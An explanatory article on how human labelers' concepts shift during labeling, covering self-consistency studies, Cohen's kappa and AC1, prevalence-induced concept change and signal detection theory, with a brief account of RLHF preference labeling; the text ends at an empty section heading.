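# How labelers' concepts change during labeling, and the inconsistent labels that result

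## What labeling asks of a person, and how consistency is measured

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples that come with the right answer. To build a filter for web pages about travel, a team collects a few thousand pages, a person marks each one "travel" or "not travel", and a learning algorithm looks for patterns in the words and links that separate the two groups. The result is a model, a procedure that predicts whether an unmarked page is about travel. The marks are called labels, the person who supplies them is the labeler (many papers write "annotator" or "rater"), and the category the labeler must recognise is the target concept.

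People often work out what they mean by "travel" while they are labeling pages, so they may judge the two-hundredth page by a different standard from the tenth. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this change in the labeler's own idea of the target concept "concept evolution". It can leave the labels inconsistent with one another, and the learning algorithm cannot detect that the standard changed partway through.

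### How labels reach a model

Labelers traditionally have little direct contact with the model. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists criticised the grouping in a meeting ("this cluster is too small"), and the specialists then recomputed everything for the next meeting.

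Interactive machine learning shortens that loop to seconds. In Crayons, a system that Fails and Olsen presented in 2003, a user paints a few strokes on a picture to mark foreground and background. The system immediately shows how it would divide the whole picture, and the user paints again where the division is wrong. Most users said they were looking for the misclassified parts, so each new label depended on the model's last output. The user's goal can also depend on that output. Students who built gesture-controlled musical instruments with a tool called Wekinator sometimes changed what they wanted the instrument to do after seeing what the model could learn.

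Language models learn from human judgments less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Many such choices make up a preference dataset. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring the chosen answer above the other. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. No person reads most of these new answers, so the raters' standard affects them only through the reward model. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count picking the better AI response as a form of annotation, like scoring an essay. The rater's task is much like sorting travel pages, except that "better" is usually a vaguer category than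 "travel".

### The assumption of one correct label

Most of these methods assume that each item has one correct label, which a labeler reports with some error. In the simplest version, every labeler is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and errors are independent. A majority vote of three or more labelers is then more accurate than a single label. If three labelers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. More complex versions estimate separate error rates for each labeler and each category, but typically hold those rates fixed from the first item to the last.

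Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that the assumption works for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but often fails for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Two careful people may give different but defensible answers to the second kind of question, and a majority vote discards one of them. Harvey and colleagues add that the true value of what a label is meant to capture may be unknown, contested or nonexistent. From 132 publications and ten interviews, they identified five sources of bad labels: labelers who ignore instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items that contain too little information, judgments that rest on personal values, and labelers from the wrong population (such as an AI system answering a survey of human preferences).

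That list does not include change over time. Concept evolution is probably closest to the second entry, since a labeler may interpret unclear instructions one way in the first week and another way in the third. One interviewee came close to describing it, saying that as a person codes data "your understanding of the construct will change".

The assumption also shapes how systems treat the labeler. In active learning, the program picks the items it is least sure of and asks a person to label them. The usual technical term for that person is "oracle", which implies someone who always knows the right label. Amershi and colleagues recount an experiment in which people taught a robot this way. The constant questions annoyed them, and some lost track of what they were teaching.

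### Four reasons why two labels differ

Suppose the page in front of the labeler is a list of the ten best street-food stalls in Bangkok. Is it about travel?

A slip occurs when a labeler thinks a page is about travel but presses the wrong key. If the labeler sees the page again a minute later, the answer will be right, because their idea of travel has not changed. The standard model of labeling error fits slips well, and a second opinion usually removes them.

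Or the labeler may answer "no" on Monday, taking "travel" to mean pages that help someone plan a trip, such as timetables and hotel listings. Over the next two days the labeler sees museum guides, beach reviews and many restaurant lists, and by Wednesday takes "travel" to mean anything a visitor to a city might want to read. This change is called concept evolution. The labeler now answers "yes" to a nearly identical page about Hanoi. Each answer was correct under the definition the labeler was using that day, so checking for careless work won't reveal a problem, but the training set now holds two almost interchangeable pages with opposite labels.

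A second labeler who writes about restaurants for a living may believe such pages are about food and label them that way every time. Two people can therefore keep disagreeing even though each is consistent. Collecting more labels does not settle the disagreement, because a vote only shows which view is more common among the people who happened to be hired.

In concept drift, the fourth case, the change happens in the world rather than in the labeler's mind. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In virtual drift, only the mix of items changes, as when summer brings more beach pages and fewer ski reports. In real drift, the relation between an item's features and its correct label changes. For example, a page of quarantine rules had little to do with planning a holiday in 2018 but a great deal to do with it in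 2021, even for a labeler whose definition of travel stayed the same.

Kulesza and colleagues use "concept evolution" to mean a change in the labeler's concept during labeling, and that is the sense used from here on. Researchers who study data streams, meaning items that arrive continuously, were already using the phrase for something else. It appears in the title of Masud, Chen and colleagues' 2010 paper, *Addressing concept-evolution in concept-drifting data streams*, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines it as the rise of new classes in the stream. For example, if recipes start to arrive in a stream of pages being sorted into news, sport and travel, that is concept evolution in the stream sense, even though nobody has changed their mind.

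The four are harder to tell apart in real data than in theory. The natural test is to give the same person the same item twice, which measures self-consistency (often called "intra-annotator agreement") rather than agreement between labelers. Repeating the identical page rules out a change in the mix of pages, but it cannot by itself rule out real drift. Researchers rarely run this test, and one person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues doubted that anyone ever had. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-consistency.

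Abercrombie and colleagues then had sixteen crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, including spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, and label the same items again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary data, because the researchers picked items on which earlier labelers had disagreed. But the two figures are close, so a good part of what looks like disagreement between people may be inconsistency in each person's own labels.

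A label that changes after two weeks is good evidence of instability but weak evidence of its cause, because a slip, a guess on a hard item and a revised standard can all produce the same change. The researchers had hoped to separate subjective items from ambiguous or difficult ones by comparing agreement between labelers with each labeler's self-consistency. Subjective items should have low agreement but high self-consistency, and ambiguous or difficult items should score low on both. But two experts who sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward barely agreed with each other, and their sorting had no significant relation to the two scores.

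### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The percentages so far are raw agreement, the share of items that receive the same label twice, whether from two people or from one person in two sessions. Raw agreement is easy to read but hard to compare across tasks. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two people who label at random will match on half the items if there are two equally likely categories, and on a third if there are three. A rare category distorts the figure far more. Artstein, writing alone, gives the example of finding gene-renaming phrases in a text of about 19,000 words, about 200 of which qualify. Two labelers who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

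Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels kept their overall proportions but were otherwise unrelated. With two categories, p_e is the product of the two "yes" shares plus the product of the two "no" shares. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

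The correction for chance agreement can greatly change how consistent a labeler appears. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that machine-learning experts who labeled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, gave the same answer 81.7% of the time on average. Suppose a labeler with that level of agreement called half the pages positive in each session. Then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.817 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.63, which suggests a fairly steady labeler. Suppose instead that the labeler called a tenth of the pages positive in each session. Then p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ = (0.817 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.02, which is no better than chance.

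Page counts help explain the second result. A tenth of 200 is 20 travel pages per session. For raw agreement to be near 82%, about 18 of the original 20 must have lost the label and 18 others gained it, leaving only 2 pages labeled "travel" both times. Choosing 20 pages at random in each session would also give an average overlap of 2. Nearly all the agreement comes from pages that were not labeled "travel" in either session.

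Not everyone accepts that verdict. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 84% and κ was 0.04, because almost every trial had randomised individuals. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* puts the complaint well: if raters call most cases positive because most cases are positive, κ cannot credit them for being right. Zec and colleagues recommend a rival coefficient, AC1, which keeps the shape of the formula but, for two categories, sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of positive labels. On their trials AC1 was 0.88. Applied to a raw agreement of 81.7%, with the same share of positives in both sessions, the two coefficients part company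 as the category gets rarer:

| Share of pages labeled "travel" | p_e for κ | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.78 |

The argument for AC1 looks weak for a travel filter. In the bottom row, AC1 is 0.78 for a labeler who picked out the same travel page only about twice in twenty, and the travel pages are the ones the filter has to learn. κ is not much use either unless it is reported with the prevalence, which is the share of items that belong to the target concept. In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) constructed two cases with the same raw agreement, 90%, but κ values of 0.80 and −0.048. They advised researchers to report several coefficients together.

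Self-consistency can also vary a good deal between tasks for the same person. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a single expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's κ with their own earlier work ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the myths for where segments begin, but only from 0.17 to 0.29 for which function each segment has, although the expert had invented the seven categories. The numbers will not generalise from one expert, but they make it hard to call a labeler "consistent" without naming the task.

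None of these coefficients measures the quality of the labels. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong, and one observer can repeat a mistake. A labeler who keeps a poor first definition will even score higher than one who, through concept evolution, replaces it with a better one.

κ is also a poor guide to whether a labeler's standard has moved, because it can be higher when the disagreements all run the same way. Di Eugenio and Glass compare two tables of 100 items, each with 65% raw agreement. In one table the 35 disagreements run both ways, 15 against 20, and κ is 0.27. In the other, all 35 run the same way, and κ is 0.42. Their example concerns two coders, but the arithmetic is the same for one labeler's two sessions. When the two categories are about equally common, slips would tend to scatter in both directions, while a concept that had narrowed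 would repeatedly turn "yes" into "no". With the same raw agreement, κ is higher for the labeler whose concept narrowed. The counts of yes-to-no and no-to-yes changes show the shift directly.

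## How labeling examples changes the labeler's idea of the category

A labeler usually starts out knowing the clear cases of a category and learns where its boundaries are while labeling. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person sorting web pages into gardening and not gardening. At first the person labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening, but later decides that they don't belong, so the earlier labels contradict the later ones.

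The labeler starts with a vague idea of the category, and might say that gardening means growing plants at home. That definition is enough to accept a guide to pruning roses and reject a page about tax law, but not to decide whether a botanical garden's website belongs. The labeler has no reason to think about botanical gardens until one turns up. Professionals start in much the same way. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, interviewed five experts in content moderation (deciding which posts and images a platform allows) and studied 20 category definitions from the experts' own work. The experts typically began by looking through representative images for the main visual signs of a category. They then searched for borderline images to refine the definition, but had trouble finding them efficiently.

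Suppose the fortieth page is one the labeler did not foresee, giving the opening hours of a botanical garden and some notes on what is in flower. The labeler must answer yes or no, and presses "yes" because the page mentions plants and seasons. This decision is ad hoc, because the labeler has not considered what it implies for other botanical gardens, public parks or flower shows. The tool stores the "yes" but not the reason for it. Wang and colleagues use "healthy food" as their running example. Few people would mention cream when first defining that category, but a salad with a creamy dressing can force the labeler to add a rule about quantity, under which a light drizzle is acceptable and a heavy pour is not.

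Later, the labeler reaches a page about hiring the grounds of a second botanical garden for weddings. They may have forgotten the earlier decision and decide afresh, and could answer either way. Or they may remember the decision but no longer agree with it. By now they have read a few hundred pages on compost, seed catalogues and slug control, and a botanical garden seems like a day out by comparison. From then on, they consistently answer "no" to botanical gardens.

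The early labels stay as they were. An ordinary yes-or-no tool keeps no list of botanical gardens, so to find the pages that the new rule affects, the labeler would have to reread every page accepted so far. Simard and colleagues call this relabeling a huge burden. The structured labeling tools that Kulesza and colleagues built reduce it by keeping similar pages in groups. If one page in fifty is about a botanical garden, and the labeler decides at page 300 of 1,000 to stop accepting them, the finished set has about six botanical gardens marked "gardening" and fourteen marked "not gardening". The labeler would now reject all twenty, but nothing in the file marks the six as out of date.

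A change of mind like this is often an improvement, since the later definition rests on more examples. Researchers who study search engines had noticed the same thing well before 2014. They test a search engine on a fixed collection of documents that assessors have already judged relevant or irrelevant to each query. The website ComplexDiscovery quotes a 2000 paper by Voorhees, the computer scientist in charge of the TREC search evaluations. She pointed out that such a collection doesn't account for how a real user's idea of relevance changes as they go through the documents.

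### Nine experts label the same pages twice

The most direct measurement comes from Kulesza and colleagues, who had nine machine-learning experts label the same 200 web pages twice. On average, the experts repeated their own label 81.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points according to Amershi, one of the team. The average expert therefore changed about 37 labels, and the range within one standard deviation of that average is about 23 to 50. The experts knew how contradictory labels affect a model, so ignorance of those effects is unlikely to explain the changes.

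The average alone reveals little about anyone's concept. Suppose that an expert's idea of the category never moves, and that the expert simply slips on a fraction *e* of the pages, independently in each session. With two categories, the two labels for a page match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For e = 0.10 this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A steady slip rate of about 10% would therefore be enough to explain the average, even if the labelers' concepts never changed.

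The direction of the changes is more informative. If a labeler has the same probability *p* of answering "yes" to a page in both sessions, a change from "yes" to "no" is as likely as a change from "no" to "yes", since each has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This holds however hard the page is and however common the category is, so changes in the two directions should roughly balance over all 200 pages. If the labeler's concept has narrowed, more answers should change from "yes" to "no" than from "no" to "yes".

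Kulesza and colleagues checked the balance with a chi-square test of symmetry. With two categories, where *b* is the number of yes-to-no changes and *c* the number of no-to-yes changes, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If a labeler's slips are steady, χ² exceeds 3.84 only about one time in twenty, the usual threshold for significance. Suppose two labelers each change 37 labels, and both have a self-consistency of 81.5%. The first changes 26 from "yes" to "no" and 11 the other way, so χ² = 15² / 37 = 6.08. Chance would produce an imbalance that large about 1.4% of the time. The second changes 19 one way and 18 the other, so χ² = 1² / 37 = 0.03, which is well within the range expected by chance.

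Six of the nine experts changed significantly on this test. An expert with 37 changes would need a split at least as uneven as 25 to 12 to reach significance. If all nine had only been making careless mistakes at a steady rate, the chance of six or more reaching significance would be roughly one in a million.

So a steady rate of slips can't be the whole explanation, but the experts' slip rate might have changed between the sessions, rather than their concept of the category. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) repeats a warning from the methodologist Krippendorff that people asked to redo items can become careless or distracted, and can relax their standards when tired. The table shows the expected counts for four imaginary labelers who each label 200 gardening and non-gardening pages twice.

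| What the labeler does | Yes to no | No to yes | Agreement | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one concept; slips on 10% of pages both times | 18.0 | 18.0 | 82.0% | 0.0 |
| Stops accepting 20 botanical-garden pages; slips on 5% both times | 26.6 | 8.6 | 82.4% | 9.2 |
| Keeps one concept, under which 20 of the 200 pages are gardening; slips fall from 15% to 5% | 26.5 | 10.5 | 81.5% | 6.9 |
| Drops 10 pages from the category and adds 10 others; slips on 5% both times | 17.6 | 17.6 | 82.4% | 0.0 |

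The labeler in the third row has only become more careful, but the results look almost the same as those of the labeler whose concept narrowed. Gardening pages are rare in that row, so most slips wrongly accept pages outside the category. The labeler accepts about 27 such pages in the first session and rejects nearly all of them in the second. In the fourth row, the labeler's concept has changed in two places, and the changes cancel out. A significant imbalance therefore rules out a steady rate of slips, but a balanced result does not rule out concept evolution. The three experts without a significant imbalance may have changed their concepts too.

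Checking which pages changed would usually distinguish a narrower concept from a lower slip rate. In the second row, about 18 of the 27 pages that changed from yes to no are botanical gardens, whereas in the third row the changed pages have nothing in common. Amershi reports how many experts changed significantly, but not which pages they changed or in which direction. Shvets looked for a pattern in the expert's changed labels for the Sumerian myths. The repeated readings went through much the same functions but started them one step apart. Slips would be more scattered, so this looks more like the reader moved the point where one function ends and the next begins.

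The experts' totals also don't show when the standard changed. If labeling changed an expert's standard during the first session, and the expert kept the new standard for the next four weeks, labels from early in that session should change more often than labels from late in it. If the experts forgot their standard over those weeks, early and late labels should change about equally often.

### Repeats with practice in between

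In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents labeled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 influence techniques each dialogue contained. Everyone labeled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labeled the first 30 again from scratch in the fourth week.

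The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 in the first round to 1,816 in the repeat, but on average the labelers kept only 65% of the original labels for a technique. Labels for "Liking" fell by 25.2%, while those for "Labeling" (here the name of an influence technique) rose by 46.4%, and the most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". This is a real example of the fourth row of the table, where gains and losses nearly cancel. The psychologists and communication experts increased their average from 2.06 techniques per dialogue to 2.29, while the other labelers' average fell from 2.68 to 2.51.

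Labelers changed more of their labels for abstract techniques than for concrete ones. They kept 75% of their labels for "Door-in-the-face", the tactic of opening with a large request so that the real one seems modest, but only 40.8% for "Liking", which has no such visible sign. Accidental mislabeling would not produce this difference, though guessing on hard items might.

Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as learning, in which people moved from broad, intuitive categories to more specific ones. The interviews give this some support. Labelers said the boundaries between similar techniques became clearer with practice, although they could not fully explain some of their own changes. Their average certainty also rose, from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale.

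Agreement between labelers hardly rose, however, though it should have if they were all learning the same definitions. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's α, a coefficient that corrects for chance as κ does but can handle many labelers and partly overlapping sets of labels. Between labelers, α went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference well within chance. It rose a little among the psychologists and communication experts (0.383 to 0.405) and stayed flat among the rest. People became surer of their answers and changed a third of their labels, so their individual standards evidently moved, but the evidence that they moved toward the right answer is weaker.

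Practice may not fully explain the result either. After the first week, the researchers held a session to answer questions about the task. They avoided using the dialogues as examples, but the session could still have changed how people understood the techniques. The study also had no comparison group that waited the same time without labeling. Time alone may matter, since Markiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work on hate speech by Abercrombie and others, in which self-consistency fell over time.

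For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers read 1,000 passages containing the phrase "rather than", taken from papers on language processing, and marked whether each use annoyed them. "Annoying" meant only that the use annoyed the reader, so they had no written rule to forget. In each of two batches, 40 passages from early in the order appeared again later, with new identifiers to hide the repetition, which gave each person 80 repeats. One labeler gave the same label as before to 61 of the 80 (76%), and the other to 67 (84%). Few of the changes were into or out of "annoying", so most were presumably between "legitimate" and "unsure".

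On that evidence, the two labelers were fairly steady within a batch, but they look less steady between sessions, and repeats within a batch can't detect that kind of change. One labeler marked four uses from 2019 papers as annoying, all in the second batch. The same person marked 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the original 1,000, but 17.9% in a separate set labeled later. Zamaraeva and colleagues think this fits a growing sensitivity to the phrase, which the labeler reported noticing. The other labeler's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0% in the later set. That set also included passages written by language models, and a new mix of examples can shift a labeler's threshold by itself.

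*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a far more reassuring result. People rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every second rating was within one point of the first. That rules out random guessing, but it would also be true of a rater who had become one point stricter on every pair, which is a large change of standard on a five-point scale. The average signed difference between first and second ratings would show whether such a shift had occurred.

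### Agreement that falls from batch to batch

Many projects never show a labeler the same item twice, so they can only track agreement between labelers over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labeled the sentiment of tweets in seven batches of 500. The researchers measured agreement with a version of κ that calculates chance agreement as if every category were equally likely. κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The most common disagreement by far was between "negative" and "neutral". Political and social commentary in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, so a criticism can look like a plain statement of fact.

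Agreement would follow this pattern if the three students' standards slowly diverged. They had trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, so they probably began with similar ideas of "negative", but each could have settled borderline cases differently once they worked separately. Tiredness would also produce this pattern. Two of the three gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which the researchers interpret as labeling on autopilot. All three also sped up over time, but speed explains little, because the largest gain came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady.

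The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. This difference may have causes other than changes in the students' standards. The students labeled the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, which suggests that they were working in the same sitting, perhaps in the same room, and may have talked. The longest gaps also came in the later batches, some of which overlapped with university deadlines. Elapsed time, tiredness and outside pressure all rose together, and their effects can't be separated by comparing students with one another. Each student would have to label some of the early tweets again.

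### Steady accuracy over months

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. They expected people who repeat one small task for weeks to tire and do worse work. To test this, they analysed millions of contributions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such tasks, over periods of three to nine months. Some workers described images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked whether a question and answer fitted an image.

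Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed little, from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for the checking task. On average, individual workers' accuracy ended about three percentage points from where it began. Their first five tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%. The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers in which they varied the accuracy required for work to be accepted. Workers kept to their usual accuracy whatever the threshold, and those whose accuracy was below the threshold tended to leave.

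A change in slip rate could explain the nine experts' lopsided changes, but in these results, hundreds of people's accuracy barely changed over long stretches of repetitive work. The comparison is loose, since a long-run average on simple tasks can't be used to tell how carefully an expert worked on two particular days. Still, a fall in slips from 15% to 5%, as in the third row of the table, would be unusually large by this standard. A change in concept therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the six.

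The crowd workers' own concepts could have changed even though their accuracy stayed flat. Hata and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched the majority of workers, so accuracy depends on how often a worker disagreed with the majority, not on which items. Of the three tasks, only the checking task had workers label items in the sense used here. In that task, the average worker disagreed with the majority on 11.9% of votes at the start and 11.0% at the end. If a worker with those averages disagreed on as many of the same items as possible both times, they would repeat their own label 99.1% of the time. If they disagreed on entirely different items, they would repeat it 77.1% of the time, which is lower than the average self-consistency of the nine experts.

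The material also gave workers' concepts little opportunity to change the labels. The researchers told workers to keep their descriptions factual, and a typical one was "a dog is jumping to catch a frisbee." Six months after the original collection, the researchers had new workers vote on 15,000 descriptions and question-answer pairs, and the majority verdict matched the first one 99.3% of the time. Such high agreement means that most of these items were not borderline, and a change in a labeler's concept mainly affects the labels of borderline items.

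Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are borderline and the majority accepts ten of them. A worker who accepts all 20 at first and later rejects all 20 has reversed their rule for borderline items. Their accuracy stays the same, because they match the majority on ten of the 20 both times.

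## How the mix and order of examples move the boundary

A labeler who changes their mind about botanical gardens has usually learned something about the category. But the boundary can also move without any learning, because people judge an item partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently. If the mix of items changes, a labeler can mark the same page "no" one week and "yes" the next.

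In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for such comparisons, the range-frequency rule:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items seen, (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min), where s is the item's value on the relevant scale. F is the share of the other items that rank below it, (r − 1) / (N − 1), where r is its rank from the bottom among N items. The weight w sets how much R and F each count. Rufus Pollock, in *theories of contextual judgement*, puts w at about 0.5 in experiments.

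Suppose a labeler sees 101 pages that range from "nothing to do with gardening" to "entirely about gardening", and answers "yes" whenever J is above 0.5. A botanical garden's page is 0.4 of the way along that range. If 40 of the other 100 pages rank below it, J = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, and the answer is "no". If the next batch has far more pages on tax law and football, so that 70 of the other 100 rank below the botanical garden's page, J = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The answer is now "yes", although the page and the cutoff are the same.

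### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people's categories shift in this way. In Study 1, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 colored dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue in 100 steps. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of that range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there.

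The students who saw the stable mix classified dots in the last 200 trials just as they had in the first 200. Those who saw fewer blue dots began to call some dots blue that they would not have called blue earlier. Levari and colleagues named this tendency to widen a category as its examples become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change."

The range-frequency rule predicts a shift in this direction. Suppose the dots are spread evenly within each half of the scale, w is 0.5, and only recent dots count. With a 50–50 mix, J reaches 0.5 at the midpoint of the scale. When 94% of dots come from the purple half, the fraction of dots below position x in that half is 1.88x, so J = 0.5x + 0.94x = 1.44x. J then reaches 0.5 at x = 0.35, well inside the purple half.

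Warnings, instructions and bonuses did not stop the effect. In Study 2, students widened the category even though the researchers had told them that blue dots would become less common. In Study 3, the researchers asked one group to give a repeated dot the same answer as before, and gave another group the same instruction plus an offer of $10 bonuses for the five most consistent people. Both groups still shifted. On the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was about 30% smaller in the group offered bonuses than in a group given no instruction, and slightly larger in the group given only the instruction. Asking labelers to be consistent may therefore achieve little, at least when they cannot see their earlier answers.

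An abrupt drop in blue dots had much the same effect as a gradual one (Study 4). When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the students narrowed the category (Study 5).

The last two studies used categories closer to those in real labeling work. In Study 6, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to call milder faces threatening. In Study 7, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. After the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to tell people that a plant relieves itching and then give it to them, when it would make them itch. A content moderator whose platform has just removed most of its worst posts is in a similar position.

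None of these students received new information about what "blue" or "unethical" means. This kind of change therefore differs from the learning that Markiewicz and colleagues saw in their interviews, though both would make early and late labels follow different standards. This kind of change is less likely to explain why the nine machine-learning experts contradicted themselves, since they labeled the same 200 pages both times.

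### Why people also miss rare targets

Older research found the opposite. When a target is rare, people searching for it tend to miss a larger share of the examples that do appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in airport baggage screening and cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when only the prevalence changed.

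Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates two possible reasons for such a rise. People may have become worse at telling targets from other items, or they may demand more evidence before saying "yes". If H is the share of targets a person accepts and A the share of non-targets they wrongly accept (the false-alarm rate), the two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

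c = −[z(H) + z(A)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first measure, d′, is the ability to tell the two apart. The second, c, is called the criterion, and a higher value means a stricter labeler.

Suppose a labeler accepts 84% of travel pages and 16% of other pages. Then d′ is about 2.0 and c is 0. If the same labeler later accepts 60% of travel pages and 4% of other pages, d′ is still about 2.0, but c has risen to 0.75. The labeler tells the pages apart as well as before, but the miss rate has risen from 16% to 40%.

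Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found that the criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, with no reliable change in d′. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, a pattern that often means weaker results went unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because they lacked the necessary data.

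Becoming stricter is sensible for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose a blood cell looks equally typical of a cancerous and a normal cell. It has a 50% chance of being cancerous if half the cells in the stream are, but only a 10% chance if a tenth are, which makes "no" the better guess. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, saw the same tendency in a small neural network trained on a sequence that went from an even mix to 90% of one category. On an unbalanced test, it identified virtually all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. A labeler who behaves like this makes fewer mistakes overall but more on the category the project is meant to find.

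### How feedback reverses the direction

When targets were rare, Levari's students became more willing to call something a target, while baggage screeners became less willing. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference. People in the older search experiments often learned after each answer whether they had been right, but Levari's students never did.

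To test this, they analysed data from 51 people who judged blue and purple dots both with and without feedback. In each condition, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop, as in the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue, as in Levari's studies. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, and those who started without feedback showed the same reversal between conditions.

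Lyu and colleagues explain this by what a person can monitor. If a labeler gets 10% of blue dots and 10% of other dots wrong, then in 100 dots with an even mix they say "blue" 50 times and make five errors of each kind. When only ten of the 100 dots are blue, they say "blue" 18 times and make one miss and nine false alarms. With feedback, the labeler notices that nearly all the errors are false alarms and becomes stricter. Without feedback, the labeler notices only that "blue" answers have dropped from 50 to 18, may suspect that their standard has become too strict, and relaxes it.

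Many labeling projects give feedback on some items but not others. On most items nobody knows the right answer, so the labeler receives no feedback. Some projects also insert gold-standard items, which experts have already labeled, and tell the labeler at once whether their answer was right. The proportion of positives among those items may then affect the labeler's boundary more than the proportion in the rest of the stream.

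Information about prevalence can have the same effect as feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reviews studies in which people became stricter without feedback because they knew, or had been told, that targets were rare. In Levari's Study 2, however, a warning made no difference. This may be because the warning gave a direction but no figure, and because "blue" has no agreed boundary to check answers against, whereas a blood cell either is cancerous or isn't. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suspect that it matters how clear the correct answer is, but note that no study has tested this systematically. If they are right, vague categories such as "toxic" or "the better answer" are the most likely to widen as clear examples become rare.

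### How well the findings replicate

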